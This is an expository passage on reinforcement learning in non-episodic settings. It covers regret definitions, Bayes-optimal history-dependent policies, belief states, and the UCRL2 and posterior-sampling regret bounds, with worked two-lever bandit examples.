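# Regret bounds and optimal history-dependent policies when decisions are never reset

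## What do policy, history and regret mean when nothing resets?

Reinforcement learning studies agents that choose actions one after another, receive numerical rewards along the way, and must learn from experience which actions earn reward. Much of its theory and most of its test problems let the agent start again, as when a board game ends and the pieces go back to their opening squares. Many real decisions cannot be reset. A doctor who treats one patient over many years cannot try a drug, return the patient to the original condition, and try another.

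There are two main standards for judging an agent when nothing resets. Regret measures how much reward the agent loses compared with one that knew from the start how its surroundings worked. The other standard is optimality under a prior. Before the first step, a planner assigns a probability to each way the surroundings might work, then looks for the rule of behaviour with the highest expected reward. Both standards use the same few definitions.

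### Histories, environments and policies

At each discrete time step, the agent takes an *action* and then receives an *observation*, which includes a *reward* between 0 and 1. The *history* is the sequence of actions and observations so far. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a robot. Its actions are motor movements and data packets, its observations come from cameras and other sensors, and its reward comes from a human supervisor or from a module that checks whether the robot has reached its goal. The number of possible histories grows quickly with length. With only two actions and two possible observations, each step can go four ways, so there are more than a million histories of length ten.

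An *environment* is a rule that gives the probabilities of the next observation from the history and the latest action. These probabilities can depend on events any number of steps back. *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism* gives the example of a bird that steps on levers to get seeds. One possible lever always gives seeds if the bird last stepped on a different lever, and gives them half the time otherwise. The probability of getting seeds from that lever therefore depends on the bird's previous step.

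Theorists usually work with a simpler kind of environment, the *Markov decision process*, in which the latest observation, called the *state*, contains everything from the past that matters for what comes next. The simplest case is a *bandit*, named after the slot machine. It has a single state, and the chances of each payoff depend only on which lever the agent pulls. *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism* proves that taking the whole history as the state turns any environment into a Markov decision process. This helps little, because the usual learning algorithms for Markov decision processes rely on visiting each state many times, and a history never occurs twice.

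A *policy* is a rule that gives the probabilities of the next action. A *history-dependent* policy may use the whole history, while a *stationary* policy uses only the current state, so it gives the same probabilities whenever that state recurs. For example, the bird follows a history-dependent policy if it chooses its first lever by coin flip, then steps on the lever with the best record two times in three and otherwise picks at random. An agent that already knows its Markov decision process can generally do as well with a stationary policy as with any other, at least over an endless stream. But "learning agents are not Markov", as Leike puts it. An agent that is still learning cannot do as well with a stationary policy, because it may return to the same state with very different evidence about what to do there.

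A policy and an environment together assign a probability to every possible history. This probability is the product of the probabilities at each step: the policy's probability for the first action, the environment's probability for the observation that follows, the policy's probability for the second action given both, and so on. An *expected* reward is the average reward over histories, weighted by these probabilities. This model treats the agent and environment as separate, interacting only through actions and observations. Leike considers this accurate for a program that plays chess but often false for real agents, which are part of the world they act in.

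### What a reset provides

An *episodic* problem stops from time to time and goes back to a starting state. A *non-episodic* problem is one continuing stream of interaction that never resets. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, distinguishes the two by whether the system can enter a terminal state, which ends the interaction and after which a new episode may begin.

Resets limit the harm a mistake can do, since the next episode starts clean. They also make a policy's performance easy to measure. Bowling and Elelimy (2025) point out in *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning* that each episode gives an independent sample of a stationary policy's return, so an experimenter can run the policy many times and take the mean. A single stream of experience has no such repetitions. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) state this formally in *Position*, where all experience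 after a given history is a continuation of that history. One of their examples is the ride-sharing company Lyft, where each match with a passenger moves the driver and so changes which matches are possible afterwards.

An agent that is never reset can still return to an earlier place. A robot can walk back to the door it came in by, but it has to get there by its own actions, which uses up time steps, and it arrives with a longer history. The stream of decisions can also be finite. A single run of ten decisions, with no second run, is non-episodic in the same sense.

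Bowling and Elelimy observe that most benchmarks are episodic and that researchers often cut naturally continuing simulations, such as Minecraft, into episodes for training. *Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic* (2025) reports that Soft Actor-Critic, a standard algorithm for training simulated robots, performs worse without resets and visits a less diverse set of states. The resets may have been helping the agent explore.

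Learning in continuing problems is also much less well understood in theory than learning in episodes, according to Zamir, Zurek and Chen (2026) in *Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs*. They add that, without resets, useful bounds on the classical form of regret need some extra assumption about the environment, for example that the agent can get from any state to any other.

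### Adding up an endless stream of rewards

Rewards in an endless stream can add up to infinity under good and bad policies alike, so the plain total will not do as a score. The usual remedy is a *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1 by which each further step of delay multiplies the weight of a reward. The discounted reward of policy π in environment μ is

V(π, μ) = (1 − γ) · E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

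where rₜ is the reward at step t and E is the expected value when π acts in μ. The factor 1 − γ in front keeps the result between 0 and 1. Murphy reads discounting as uncertainty about survival, with a chance of 1 − γ at each step that the interaction ends. At γ = 0.99 the agent can expect to last about a hundred steps. A reward of 1 that takes 15 steps to reach then counts for 0.86, against 0.84 if it takes 17. At γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts.

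The alternative is the *long-run average reward*, also known as the gain:

G(π, μ) = lim (n → ∞) (1/n) · E[r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ]

This measure treats all steps alike, so an agent can waste its first million steps and lose nothing, provided that the waste does no lasting damage and the agent does well from then on. A fixed discount factor has the opposite fault, because steps far enough in the future hardly count.

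*General Discounting versus Average Reward* (Hutter, 2006) compares the average reward over the first n steps with the discounted reward from step k onwards. It proves, for essentially arbitrary environments, that if both converge as n and k grow, they converge to the same value. The average can converge even when the discounted reward does not. If the rewards alternate 1, 0, 1, 0 forever, the average converges to 0.5, while the discounted reward at γ = 0.9 alternates between about 0.53 and 0.47, depending on whether the next reward is 1 or 0.

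### Regret, with two levers

Suppose an agent has ten pulls to divide between two levers as it likes, with no second round. The steady lever gives a reward of 0.6 every time. The uncertain lever gives either 1 every time or 0 every time, each with probability one half, and the agent does not know which. The environment is μ₁ if the uncertain lever gives 1 and μ₀ if it gives 0. The agent sees the reward from each pull and tries to maximize the total. With only ten rewards, discounting is unnecessary, so V can stand for their expected total.

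Before the first step, the agent or its designer assigns a probability w(μ) to each environment μ. These probabilities are called the *prior*. Here w(μ₁) = w(μ₀) = ½.

Someone who knew the environment from the start would collect 10 in μ₁, by pulling the uncertain lever throughout, and 6 in μ₀, by leaving it alone. This highest available expected reward is the *informed optimum*, V⋆(μ). Regret is the shortfall from it:

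R(π, μ) = V⋆(μ) − V(π, μ)

Regret measures the learner against another policy, called the *comparator*. *Information-Theoretic Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning based on Duality* (Bongole, Gouverneur and colleagues, 2024) allows the learner to use the whole history but restricts the comparator to the current state. This restriction puts the comparator at little disadvantage because it has nothing left to learn from the past.

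For long streams, the benchmark is usually the best long-run average reward, or gain, that any policy attains. Zamir and colleagues define regret after n steps as n times this gain minus the reward the agent has collected. With rewards between 0 and 1, no policy's regret can exceed n. *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (2026) treats a learning algorithm as a history-dependent policy and uses *sublinear* expected regret to distinguish a reasonable algorithm from an arbitrary policy. Regret is sublinear if its ratio to n tends to zero as n grows.

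Zamir and colleagues also study a discounted variant in which the comparator restarts at every step from the state the agent has just reached. This test is gentler in one respect, because if an early mistake has ruined the agent's prospects, the comparator starts from the same bad state. Unqualified, "regret" means the loss against the informed optimum, counted from the first step.

A policy still has a different regret in each environment, and *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2017) names this as a difficulty for anyone who wants to compare algorithms. One way to get a single number is *worst-case regret*, the largest regret over all environments in a class M:

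Worst(π) = max over μ in M of R(π, μ)

Another is *Bayesian regret*, which averages over the environments with the weights of the prior:

Bayes(π) = Σ w(μ) · R(π, μ), summed over μ in M

The lever example shows how much these can differ. A bandit has only one state, so a stationary policy must pull the uncertain lever with the same probability p at every step. Its regret is 4(1 − p) in μ₁ and 6p in μ₀.

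| Probability p of pulling the uncertain lever | Regret in μ₁ | Regret in μ₀ | Worst-case regret | Bayesian regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| 0.4 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 1 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 3 |

Among these policies, the one with p = 0.4, where the two losses are equal, minimises worst-case regret, while never pulling the uncertain lever minimises Bayesian regret. All these policies ignore the lever's past rewards, although one pull would identify the environment.

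### A guarantee or a plan

A regret guarantee states that a particular policy's regret after n steps is at most a stated amount in every environment of the class. It requires no prior. As Murphy notes, the designer has to build in exploration by hand, for example through randomness or optimism about actions the agent has rarely tried. A proof then bounds the loss that the agent's initial ignorance can cause.

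Optimality under a prior w picks out the *Bayes-optimal policy*, the history-dependent policy with the highest expected reward when w gives the probability of each environment. For the levers, this policy is a single rule, fixed before the first pull, that covers every sequence of payoffs the ten pulls could produce. The rule already includes any exploration that raises expected total reward, but somebody has to supply the prior. Murphy counts among the advantages of the Bayesian approach that a prior can carry knowledge from earlier tasks and allows long-range planning. In favour of minimising regret, he points out that it can cope with changes nobody modelled, and even with an adversary who picks the observations. With the two levers, a guarantee of low worst-case regret has to hold in μ₁ and μ₀ separately, whereas a planner who accepts the prior can trade a loss in one against a gain in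 the other.

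## How can a policy that never changes still learn?

A good policy for the two levers is to pull the uncertain lever first, then keep pulling it if it gives 1 or switch to the steady lever for the other nine steps if it gives 0. This rule stays the same throughout the ten pulls, but the agent behaves differently in μ₁ and μ₀ because its later actions depend on the first payoff, which differs between the two.

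In μ₁ the agent collects 10. In μ₀ it gets nothing from the first pull and 0.6 from each of the other nine, for a total of 5.4. With prior weights of one half, the expected total is 7.7. An agent that ignores its history can expect at most 6, because each pull of the uncertain lever is worth 0.5 on average and each pull of the steady lever is worth 0.6. The extra 1.7 comes from letting later actions depend on the first payoff.

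Memory can help even when the agent already knows its environment. *The Importance of Non-Markovianity in Maximum State Entropy Exploration* (Mutti, De Santi and Restelli, 2022) describes an agent that starts between two rooms with just enough steps to see all of both. If its policy uses only the current position, the agent can do no better than choose a room at random whenever it stands in the middle, so half the time it enters the same room twice. The policy "enter the room you have not visited" covers both rooms every time.

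### What changes when an agent updates

People use the word "updating" for three kinds of change. The first is a change of memory or belief, as when the agent records that the uncertain lever gave 1 and then assigns probability 1 to μ₁. The second is a change of stored parameters, as when a training procedure adjusts the weights of a neural network after each reward. The third is a change of the rule itself, as when an engineer replaces the agent's program halfway through for reasons that are not in the agent's history.

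Only the engineer's intervention changes the policy, if a policy is a map from histories to probabilities of actions. To see why a change of parameters does not, take any learning algorithm that starts with parameters θ₀, computes new ones after each step by some formula U, and picks actions with probabilities f that depend on the current parameters:

θₜ₊₁ = U(θₜ, aₜ, oₜ)

π(a | h) = f(a | θ(h))

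Starting from θ₀ and applying U once for each step of a history h gives θ(h), the algorithm's parameters after h. Since θ(h) depends on nothing else, the second line is a complete policy that could be written out before the first step. The parameters change as the history grows, but the map π stays the same. A program that switches strategy after a hundred failures also follows a fixed policy, because the history determines the switch. So does a limited agent that can only choose among a few simple policies, because its rule for choosing is itself a history-dependent policy.

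Some algorithms also use random numbers that never appear in the history. *Posterior sampling*, also called Thompson sampling, draws one environment at random from the agent's current beliefs and follows the optimal policy for that environment for a while. Leike treats it as a single stochastic policy. With the two levers and a fresh draw before each pull, the agent pulls each lever with probability one half until it has tried the uncertain one, then stays with the better one. The expected total is about 7.5, because the random draws delay the test by about one pull on average, and each pull of delay lowers the expected total by 0.2. If the agent keeps each draw for several steps, the history does not show which environment was drawn, but it still determines the probability of each possible draw, and so of each next action.

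### The mixture environment

A planner who is unsure about the environment can fold the prior and all the candidate environments into one. For a history h, let μ(h) be the product of the probabilities that environment μ gives to the observations in h. The *mixture environment* ξ averages these products under the prior:

ξ(h) = Σ w(μ) · μ(h), summed over μ in M

To get the probability of the next observation o after history h and action a, divide the probability of the longer history by that of the shorter one:

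ξ(o | h, a) = Σ w(μ) · μ(h) · μ(o | h, a) / ξ(h) = Σ w(μ | h) · μ(o | h, a)

where

w(μ | h) = w(μ) · μ(h) / ξ(h)

The last line is Bayes' rule. The weights w(μ | h) are the *posterior*, the probabilities of the environments given the history. No separate update rule is needed, because calculating conditional probabilities in ξ produces the posterior, while ξ itself stays the same. *A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2009) proves that a mixture of environments is itself an environment, and describes learning as implicit in this set-up.

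The policy's own probabilities don't appear in these formulas because they cancel. The agent picks its action from the history alone, so these probabilities would multiply the numerator and the denominator by the same factor. The agent learns about the environment from what follows an action, not from having chosen it.

With the original levers, a single payoff removes all uncertainty. With a noisier lever, the mixture's predictions change more gradually. Suppose the uncertain lever is equally likely to be good, giving 1 with probability 0.8, or bad, giving 1 with probability 0.2, and gives 0 otherwise. Under the mixture, the first pull succeeds with probability 0.5. After one success, the posterior probability that the lever is good is 0.8, so the probability of a second success is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. After one success and one failure, the probability of success on the next pull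 is again 0.5. The chance of a payoff under the mixture therefore depends on earlier payoffs, even though successive pulls are independent for both the good lever and the bad one.

Hutter, in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*, shows that the value of a policy in the mixture is the prior average of its values in the separate environments:

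V(π, ξ) = Σ w(μ) · V(π, μ)

Finding the Bayes-optimal policy is therefore an ordinary planning problem in a single known environment, although a complicated one.

### Planning in advance and updating lead to the same actions

A designer could choose the whole policy before the first step, using only the prior. Alternatively, the agent could update its beliefs after each observation and work out the best continuation from there. Under the usual assumptions, these two procedures agree. The proof uses *backward induction*, which means solving the last step first.

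Suppose the stream ends after a fixed number of steps. Set W(h) = 0 for every history with no steps left. For every shorter history, let

W(h) = max over a of Σ ξ(o | h, a) · [r(o) + W(hao)], summed over o

where r(o) is the reward contained in observation o, and hao is the history h followed by a and o. The claim is that W(h) is the highest reward the agent can expect from h onwards, and that it gets this by always taking an action that attains the maximum.

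The claim is trivial for histories with no steps left. Suppose it holds for all histories with k steps left, and take a history h with k + 1. If the agent takes action a and observes o, it receives r(o) and reaches history hao. With k steps left, it can then expect at most W(hao), so action a is worth at most the sum in the formula. The best action is worth W(h), and the agent achieves this value by choosing a maximising action at every step. Repeating this argument back to the empty history gives a single policy that is best both at the start and after every history.

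The formula for ξ(o | h, a) connects the fixed policy with updating because, after h, the mixture predicts the future by averaging the environments under their posterior weights. Expected remaining reward in the mixture therefore equals posterior expected reward, so an agent that updates and replans after h maximises the same quantity that the designer already maximised for that history. As Leike puts the result, visiting a history does not change the action the Bayes-optimal policy specifies there.

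If a designer finds an optimal plan by some other method, the conclusion covers only the histories that the plan can reach. If the plan fell short by ε after a history of positive probability q, repairing it there would raise the expected total by qε, so the plan could not have been optimal. Where q is zero, the plan can do anything without lowering the expected total. Leike also warns that the result does not carry over to plans that are only nearly optimal. A plan that is 0.01 below the best at the start can be one unit below it after a history of probability 0.01.

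The two-lever case can be solved by induction on n, the number of pulls left. Suppose the agent has not yet tried the uncertain lever. If it tries that lever now, the good case contributes 0.5n to the expected reward, and the bad case, in which the agent goes back to the steady lever, contributes 0.3(n − 1). The total is 0.8n − 0.3, compared with 0.6n for never trying it. With one pull left, the steady lever is better, by 0.6 to 0.5. With two or more, testing the uncertain lever is better, and delaying the test only loses reward. At n = 10 the test has an expected reward of 7.7, so the policy of trying the uncertain lever once and then keeping the better one is Bayes-optimal.

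Hutter writes the general solution as one long formula that alternates maxima and averages. It takes the maximum over the first action, then the average over the first observation, then the maximum over the second action, and so on. This order determines what the agent knows when it chooses each action.

| When the agent chooses its actions | Highest expected total |
|---|---|
| All ten before seeing any payoff | 6 |
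| Each one after seeing the earlier payoffs | 7.7 |
| All ten after learning the environment | 8 |

The 8 in the last row is the informed optimum averaged over the prior, (10 + 6) / 2. The agent that has to learn gets 0.3 less because its test loses it 0.6 in μ₀, which has probability one half.

According to *Regret Analysis of the Finite-Horizon Gittins Index Strategy for Multi-Armed Bandits* (2015), Bradt and colleagues found the optimal solution to this kind of problem in 1956, for one known and one unknown lever and a fixed number of pulls. *Markovian restless bandits and index policies* (2026) describes their solution for levers that either succeed or fail. The player computes a number, now called an *index*, from the current posterior and the number of pulls left, and pulls the unknown lever whenever its index is at least the known lever's success rate. For the untried lever in the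 example, the index with n pulls left is n/(n + 1). With ten pulls left, the untried lever would be worth testing even if the steady lever gave 0.9 every time. With one pull left, the index is 0.5, so the untried lever is not worth testing if the steady lever gives 0.6.

A recent problem from online retail has much the same structure. *Optimal Exploration of New Products under Assortment Decisions* (Baek, Dinev and Lykouris, 2026) models a shop that can display only a few products at a time, where the first purchase of a new product reveals its quality through a review. The shop's policy maps the record of displays, purchases and reviews to the next display. With one new product and equal revenue per sale, the optimal policy shows that product alongside the most attractive established ones until somebody buys it, then shows whichever products are best. Posterior sampling explores too little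 here, and its regret can be arbitrarily larger than that of the optimal policy. The model has an infinite horizon without discounting, so exploring is always worthwhile. Baek and colleagues note that with a short horizon the best policy may be not to explore at all, as with the last pull of the lever.

### What the argument needs

The proof uses four assumptions:

- **Expected reward.** The induction replaces everything that could happen after hao by one average, W(hao). A planner who cared about the worst outcome, or about the spread of outcomes, could not do this.
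- **One prior.** The weights that rank plans at the start must be the same weights that Bayes' rule turns into the posterior.
- **Stable weights on future rewards.** As time passes, the agent must not change how it weighs one future reward against another.
- **Perfect memory.** The agent must be able to tell each history from every other, or it could not carry out a plan that treats them differently.

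A fixed last step and exponential discounting both satisfy the condition on weights. From step t onwards, a discount factor γ gives rewards the weights γᵗ, γᵗ⁺¹, γᵗ⁺² and so on. Dividing these by γᵗ restores the original weights, so the ranking of continuations stays the same. *A New Class of Problems in the Calculus of Variations* (2015) describes this as a peculiarity of the exponential function and warns against expecting it from other discount rates. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) points out that a planning horizon that always extends the same number of steps ahead fails the condition. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) allows the discount function to change with the agent's age and characterises the functions that keep its plans consistent. When any of the four assumptions fails, the best plan made in advance can differ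 from the best choice made later.

The equivalence between planning in advance and updating does not require an accurate prior. If the prior gives the true environment zero probability, both methods still recommend the same actions, but those actions may be bad.

The argument also assumes that a best policy exists. With finitely many actions, observations and steps, there are only finitely many deterministic policies, so one of them must be best. (Ten pulls with the noisy lever allow about 3 × 10²⁰⁸ policies, counting two as different only if they act differently on some history they can reach.) For an endless stream with discounted rewards, *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism* gives a further argument. Two policies that agree for the first m steps differ in value by at most γᵐ, which at γ = 0.99 is less than 0.01 once m reaches 459. Changing a policy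 only at late steps therefore changes its value only slightly. The set of all policies is also *compact*, which roughly means that a sequence of better and better policies cannot approach a limit outside the set. Together, these two facts guarantee that some policy attains the maximum value.

The best policy never needs to randomise. Randomising at some history gives the agent a weighted average of the actions' values, and an average cannot exceed the largest of those values. This argument does not apply to worst-case regret, where randomising did help a history-blind policy, because worst-case regret is not an average under a single prior.

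### From histories to belief states

A full history usually contains far more than the agent needs. With the noisy lever, each success multiplies the odds that the lever is good by four, and each failure divides them by four. The posterior therefore depends only on successes minus failures. There are 59,049 possible histories of ten pulls but only 21 possible values of this difference. The best action depends only on the difference and the number of pulls left.

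Backward induction over these two numbers gives a simple policy. The agent starts with the noisy lever and switches to the steady lever for good once failures outnumber successes, or if the two are equal with only two pulls left. The expected total is about 6.46, compared with 6 for the steady lever alone and 7 for someone who knew from the start whether the noisy lever was good. Under this policy, the agent never leaves the noisy lever right after a success. Berry proved such a stay-on-a-winner rule in *A Bernoulli Two-armed Bandit* for two levers with unknown success rates that are independent under the prior.

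The same compression works when the environment is a Markov decision process with unknown transition probabilities. The agent must track the current state s and its *belief* b, the posterior over the unknown probabilities. The pair (s, b) is called a *hyper-state*, and the decision process whose states are hyper-states is the *Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process*. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues, 2015) describes a standard version in which the belief is a table of counts. Suppose an action in some state can lead to two possible next states, each with a starting count of one. If the action has since led to the first three times and to the second once, the counts are 4 and 2, so the agent gives the first a probability of 4/6 the next time it takes that action in that state. It then adds one to the count for whichever state follows.

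Let W(s, b) be the highest expected discounted total from a hyper-state. It satisfies an equation of the same form as the one used in the proof, which Murphy writes with the belief update made explicit:

W(s, b) = max over a of { R(s, a) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, b, a) · W(s′, b′) }, summed over s′

Here R(s, a) is the immediate reward, P(s′ | s, b, a) is the probability of the next state averaged over the belief, and b′ is the belief after a Bayesian update on the move to s′. Exploration can be worthwhile because the sum includes the new belief b′. An action with a low immediate reward can still attain the maximum if it leads to beliefs from which the agent can expect more reward.

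Whether a Bayes-optimal policy appears to change therefore depends on what counts as the state. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning via Deep, Sparse Sampling* (2019) notes that the policy is generally adaptive in the original decision process but needs only the current hyper-state in the Bayes-adaptive one. The hyper-state includes the agent's beliefs as well as the physical state. As the agent gains experience, its beliefs change, so it may act differently in the same physical state even though it always does the same thing in the same hyper-state.

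The idea took shape in several fields. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues trace its engineering origins to Feldbaum's 1961 work on *dual control*, where a controller must steer a system while learning how it responds. *Markovian restless bandits and index policies* reports that Bellman had already treated the endless discounted case with one known and one unknown lever. His index depends only on the posterior, because an endless discounted future looks the same from every step. For Markov decision processes in general, *Better Optimism By Bayes* (2014) cites Martin (1967) and Duff (2002). Duff's *Optimal learning* defines its subject as "a pattern of behavior that yields the highest expected total reward" over the agent's entire interaction with an uncertain world.

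Writing out such a policy for every belief the agent might hold is a huge task, since the number of reachable hyper-states grows exponentially with the number of steps. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues call it unnecessarily hard, because the agent will see only one of the possible streams of evidence. Many methods therefore plan as they go, working out an action only for the hyper-state the agent has reached. If the calculation at each step is exact, the agent behaves as it would have with the complete plan from the start.

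## What does a regret bound guarantee without resets?

A regret guarantee does not require a prior, but it does require restricting the possible environments. Suppose an agent first chooses between a left and a right door, each of which locks behind it. One leads to a room that gives a reward of 1 at every step and the other to a room that gives 0, and the agent does not know which is which. If it goes left with probability p, its expected regret after T steps is about pT when the good room is on the right and (1 − p)T when it is on the left. The larger of these is at least T/2, so the worst-case regret grows in proportion to T, whatever the agent does after its first action.

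To rule out such cases, theorists usually assume that the environment is a *weakly communicating* Markov decision process. Its states fall into two groups. The agent eventually leaves the first group for good, whatever it does, and within the second it can get from any state to any other. Xu, Dong and Van Roy (2022), in *Posterior Sampling for Continuing Environments*, call this the most general class of Markov decision processes for which finite-time regret bounds are plausible. Under this condition, the *optimal gain* ρ⋆, the best long-run average reward, is the same from every starting state. A mistake can still delay the agent, but it cannot lower the best long-run average it can still achieve. Regret after T steps is, as before, Tρ⋆ minus the reward the agent has collected.

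### Diameter, bias and span

The time an agent can lose to a mistake depends on how long it takes to get back to the good states. *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (Jaksch, Ortner and Auer, 2010) measures this by the *diameter* D, which is the largest average number of steps needed to get from any state to any other, using the fastest policy for each start and destination.

A two-state example from Zamir and colleagues shows that the diameter doesn't measure how much reaching a state is worth. In state 1, the agent can stay for a reward of ½, or try to leave for a reward of 0 and succeed with probability 1/10. In state 2, staying gives a reward of 1. In the lasting version of the example, an agent that chooses to stay remains in state 2 and can collect 1 at every step. In the fleeting version, it collects 1 once and returns to state 1. Leaving state 2 gives no reward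 and leads to state 1 in both versions. The diameter is 10 either way, because getting from state 1 to state 2 takes ten attempts on average, but reaching state 2 is worth far more in the lasting version.

The *bias* h⋆(s) of a state captures this. The difference between two states' biases is the extra total reward, over the whole future, that an optimal agent gets from starting in one instead of the other. With r(s, a) for the expected reward and P(s′ | s, a) for the probability of the next state, the biases satisfy

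ρ⋆ + h⋆(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · h⋆(s′) ], summed over s′

The *span* H is the largest bias minus the smallest. In the lasting version, ρ⋆ is 1, and an agent in state 1 misses a reward of 1 on each of ten attempts to leave, so H = 10. In the fleeting version, the best policy is to stay in state 1, and ρ⋆ is ½. An agent that starts in state 2 receives a reward of 1 instead of ½ once, so H = ½.

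The span never exceeds the diameter D, because an agent in a bad state can reach the best one in at most D steps on average and loses at most 1 unit of reward per step on the way. But the diameter can be much larger than the span. If the chance of leaving state 1 were one in a million, the fleeting version would have a diameter of a million and a span of ½.

The equation for the biases also splits regret into separate losses. An action's *Bellman gap* is the amount by which it falls short of the maximum in that equation. Boone and Zhang (2024), in *Achieving Tractable Minimax Optimal Regret in Average Reward MDPs*, write expected regret as the sum of the gaps of the actions taken, plus the difference in bias between the two ends of the stream. In the lasting version, staying in state 1 has a gap of ½, while trying to leave has a gap of 0 even though it earns no reward. An agent that knows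 everything and starts in state 1 still has an expected regret of about 10, because Tρ⋆ doesn't account for the time it takes to leave. This regret comes from the difference in bias, which is at most H, so over a long stream it matters little whether the comparator's reward is Tρ⋆ or the informed optimum.

### Optimism

Jaksch and colleagues' algorithm, UCRL2, acts as though the environment were the most rewarding one consistent with the data so far. The designer supplies the number of states S, the number of actions A and an error probability δ. The algorithm divides the stream into stretches and follows one stationary policy in each. Researchers call these stretches "episodes", although nothing resets between them. Each stretch goes as follows.

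1. From the history so far, the algorithm estimates the reward and the transition probabilities of every action in every state by simple averages.
2. It forms a *confidence set* of environments close to these estimates. If the agent has tried an action N times in a state by step t, the mean reward may differ from its estimate by at most √(7 log(2SAt/δ) / 2N). The transition probabilities may differ from theirs by at most √(14S log(2At/δ) / N), adding up the differences over all next states.
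3. It searches for the environment in this set, and the policy, that together give the highest average reward.
4. It follows that policy until it has tried some action in some state as often during the stretch as in the whole stream before. Then it returns to step 1.

The confidence set starts out very wide. Two lists of probabilities can differ by at most 2 in total, so a set that allows a difference of 2 excludes nothing. With ten states, five actions, a million steps and δ = 0.05, the set excludes no transition probabilities for an action the agent has tried fewer than about 670 times in a given state.

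The search in step 3 sounds hard, since the set contains infinitely many environments. Jaksch and colleagues solve it by treating the choice of environment as part of the agent's action. Starting from u₀(s) = 0, the algorithm repeatedly computes

uᵢ₊₁(s) = max over a of { r̃(s, a) + max over p of Σ p(s′) · uᵢ(s′) }

where r̃ is the highest reward the set allows and p ranges over the transition probabilities it allows. The inner maximum takes little work. The algorithm moves as much probability as it may to the state with the highest value and takes it away from the states with the lowest. It stops when another round would raise all the values by nearly the same amount.

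The rule in step 4 keeps policy changes rare, which matters because each change can add up to D to the regret bound. There are at most SA log₂(8T/SA) stretches, which is 864 for ten states, five actions and a million steps.

Optimism works because the agent's reward can fall short of its forecast only where its estimates are poor, and the agent gathers data there. With high probability the true environment lies in the confidence set, so the forecast, which is the average reward in the optimistic environment, is at least about ρ⋆. Regret is then at most the forecast reward minus the actual reward. After N tries of an action in a state, the estimated transition probabilities are wrong by about √(S/N). States differ in value by at most D, so this error changes the forecast by about D√(S/N). Adding up 1/√N over successive tries gives about 2√N for each state and action. The sum over all SA pairs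 is largest when the agent divides its T steps equally among them, and is then of order √(SAT). Multiplying by D√S gives a total of order DS√(AT).

With its constant and logarithm, the theorem states that with probability at least 1 − δ, for every T, the regret of UCRL2 is at most

34 · DS√(AT log(T/δ))

This holds separately in every environment of diameter D. With ten states, five actions and a diameter of 10, DS√(AT) is about 224,000 after a million steps, or 22% of the largest possible loss. But the full expression, with δ = 0.05, is about 31 million, though the agent can lose at most a million. The full expression drops below T only after about 1.4 billion steps.

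Jaksch and colleagues also prove that if the best policy's average reward exceeds the next best by g, the expected regret eventually grows only like D²S²A log(T)/g. For an environment that changes up to ℓ − 1 times, they have UCRL2 discard its data on a fixed schedule. Its regret against a comparator that switches to the new best policy at each change is then of order ℓ^(1/3) T^(2/3) DS√A, up to a logarithmic factor.

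### Posterior sampling in a single stream

Posterior sampling replaces the optimistic choice with a random draw from the agent's beliefs. In an episodic problem, the agent can make a new draw at the start of each episode. In a single stream without resets, the designer has to decide when the agent redraws. If it redraws too often, it may start toward a distant state and turn back before reaching it.

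Xu and colleagues describe a 2017 rule by Ouyang and colleagues, under which the agent redraws when the current draw has lasted longer than the previous one, or when the number of times it has tried some action in some state has doubled. Such counts are of little use in a large environment, where the agent may never see the same state twice. In Xu and colleagues' own algorithm, Continuing PSRL, the agent redraws at every step with probability 1 − γ and plans with discount factor γ, so it plans about as far ahead as the draw will last. They set γ to 1 − √(SA/T), which in the example with ten states and five actions means a new draw about every 141 steps over a million-step stream. For longer streams γ has to rise, because with a fixed γ the loss per step does not shrink to zero.

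The proof uses the fact that, given the history, the drawn environment and the true one have the same probability distribution from the agent's point of view. The value of the agent's policy in the drawn environment therefore equals, on average, the value of the best policy in the true one. Regret then reduces to the difference between the same policy's performance in the two environments, and the agent's data limit that difference. The forecast of value only has to be right on average, whereas optimism requires it to be high enough every time.

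Xu and colleagues obtain a Bayesian regret bound of order τS√(AT), ignoring logarithmic factors. Here τ takes the place of the span and bounds the difference between an optimal policy's total reward over any period and the period's length times ρ⋆. With τ = 10, the example again gives about 224,000, but this now bounds the regret averaged over the prior. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) notes that an algorithm with such a bound can still learn poorly in some hard environments, and that later methods add optimism to get worst-case bounds. In 2017, Agrawal and Jia published a worst-case bound for a form of posterior sampling that improved on UCRL2's by a factor of √S. Zhang and Ji (2019), in *Regret Minimization for Reinforcement Learning by Evaluating the Optimal Bias Function*, found a mistake in the proof, so the improvement may not hold.

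Xu and colleagues also simulated RiverSwim, a chain of six states with a reward of 0.005 at the left end and 1 at the right end. The agent starts at the left and has to keep swimming right against the current. Over 50 runs without resets, Continuing PSRL did about as well as Ouyang and colleagues' algorithm. In a larger version, a neural network that redrew its value estimates in the same way had sublinear regret. The regret of a standard network that explored by taking a random action one time in ten grew at a constant rate.

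### The best possible rate

Jaksch and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can have worst-case regret below the order of √(DSAT). Their proof uses an environment made of S/2 pairs of states. In each pair, one state gives a reward of 0 and the other gives a reward of 1. The agent falls back from the reward-1 state to the reward-0 state with a small probability q. Every action in a reward-0 state leads to the reward-1 state with the same probability q, except for one action in one pair, which does so with a slightly higher probability, q + ε.

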